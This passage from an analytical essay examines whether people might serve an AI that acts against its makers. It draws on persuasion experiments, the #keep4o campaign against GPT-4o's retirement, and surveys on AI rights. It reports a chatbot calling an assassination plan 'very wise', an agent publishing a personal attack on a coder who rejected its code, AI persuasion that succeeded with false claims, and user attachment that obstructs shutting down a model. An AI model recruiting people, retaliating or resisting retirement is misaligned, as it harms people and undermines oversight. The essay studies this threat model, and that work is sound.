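| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Professional canvassers, donations | 6.6 pence | 14.7 pence |

The AI did better than the humans in every comparison, and no individual human reliably beat it. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

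Much of the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

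This matters for recruitment because someone deciding whether to break the law for an AI may already have enough information. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, they gave the AI a narrower instruction, to explain what a gift would achieve.

### From a donation to lasting service

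The effects also faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals a second time. Among them, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

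Participants could give away at most a pound, which they had just received as a bonus. The gift was legal, the cause was respectable, and nobody would punish them for it. Someone who serves an AI at personal risk has to keep choosing to do so, even when friends argue against it or the police ask questions. One conversation would probably not keep a person in that role for long.

But a chatbot can talk to the same person every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest future research on repeated conversations, which might sustain or increase the effect. Their participants also had no reason to trust their conversation partner more than any other stranger.

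People have occasionally taken great risks with a chatbot's encouragement. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. It answered that this was "very wise". Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and according to Krook the judge found that he acted partly because the chatbot encouraged him. But Chail was mentally ill and the plan was his own, whereas an AI recruiter would have to get people to adopt a plan that was not theirs.

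### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best evidence about attachment comes from users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so two weeks later.

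Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by just 381 accounts during nine days of the first protest. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and two thirds did neither.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two.

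| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way the model responded | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

There were too many posts to read by hand, so Wu sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one the campaign wanted to save. The percentages are therefore approximate.

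The last row is small but relevant to recruitment. An AI that approaches a stranger lacks the shared past that Pétain had with his veterans, but a product may have one with someone who has used it every day for a year. Nearly two thirds of the posts that mentioned such a history also mentioned trust or a relationship.

The campaigners were a small and self-selected group. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time of the second announcement, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That percentage probably counts people on free accounts, who could not choose the model, so the share among paying customers was likely higher. The Free Press Journal reported that a petition to keep GPT-4o had gathered over 20,000 signatures. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users on a discussion forum were planning street protests at OpenAI's headquarters,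 but such plans are a poor guide to turnout.

The campaign succeeded in August and failed in February, although Wu found that posting peaked around the final withdrawal. OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time and liked its warmth. It then built more of that warmth into newer models and withdrew the old one. The users had influence as customers, which shrank once most of them had moved on. Some of the rest tried to build their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

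*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that attachment of this kind is a safety problem in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If a company had to switch off a dangerous model quickly, it might face thousands of customers sincerely defending it. This could happen without the model planning it, since people will defend a product because they enjoy it.

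But complaining about a discontinued product is very different from serving an AI. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of giving too little notice and breaking promises about how long the model would remain available, complaints that customers of any company might make.

### Support for AI rights and AI successors

Other people might side with an AI on principle, without being attached to a particular model. In nationally representative surveys in 2021 and 2023, between 37 and 38 percent of Americans supported legal rights for AIs that can feel. But support for AI rights is a poor measure of support for AI rule. In one of these surveys, 80 percent of respondents said that AIs should be subservient to humans, so at least one respondent in six held both views.

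The answers also depend on who takes the survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a representative sample with people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies, and found substantial differences. Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited through Prolific. This is less of a problem for an experiment, which compares randomly assigned groups from the same pool, but the effects could be larger or smaller among people who don't sign up for such studies.

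*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what share of citizens would eventually want digital minds, meaning computers with experiences of their own, to have civil rights beyond protection from harm. The median guess among the 50 experts who answered was 30 percent, but the guesses varied widely. Some expected people with close emotional or romantic ties to digital minds to campaign for them. The GPT-4o protests resembled this on a small scale, although the campaigners mostly talked about their own loss and their rights as users.

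A few well-known writers go further and would welcome AIs as humanity's successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our descendants in his book *Mind Children* (1988). The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for a succession to AI instead of resisting it. We can't infer from these writers' prominence how many people agree with them. Someone who shares their view might still refuse to help a particular AI, for instance because it had lied about its aims or would make a poor successor.

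### Knowing service to an AI

An agent may also put pressure on someone who turns it down. Krook cites a case in which an agent published a personal attack on a coder who had rejected its code. The attack could damage the coder's reputation but could not take away his freedom.

None of this evidence tests whether people would knowingly serve an AI against their own society. The applicants on RentAHuman could not tell who was hiring. The participants in the donation experiment did not know that an AI was asking them to give, and the money was for a children's charity. The GPT-4o campaigners knew which model they were defending, but they campaigned openly and legally, against a company that wanted them to buy a newer one.

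A direct test would examine whether people help an AI when they know it is acting against its makers or their own government and expect to be punished if caught. Researchers could hardly run such a test with real stakes. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that people would refuse, because it may only mean that no AI has seriously asked. Researchers could survey people, but their answers might not predict what they would do. In 1939 most Dutch municipal clerks would probably have said that they would never register their Jewish neighbours for Germany, but clerks did so during the occupation.
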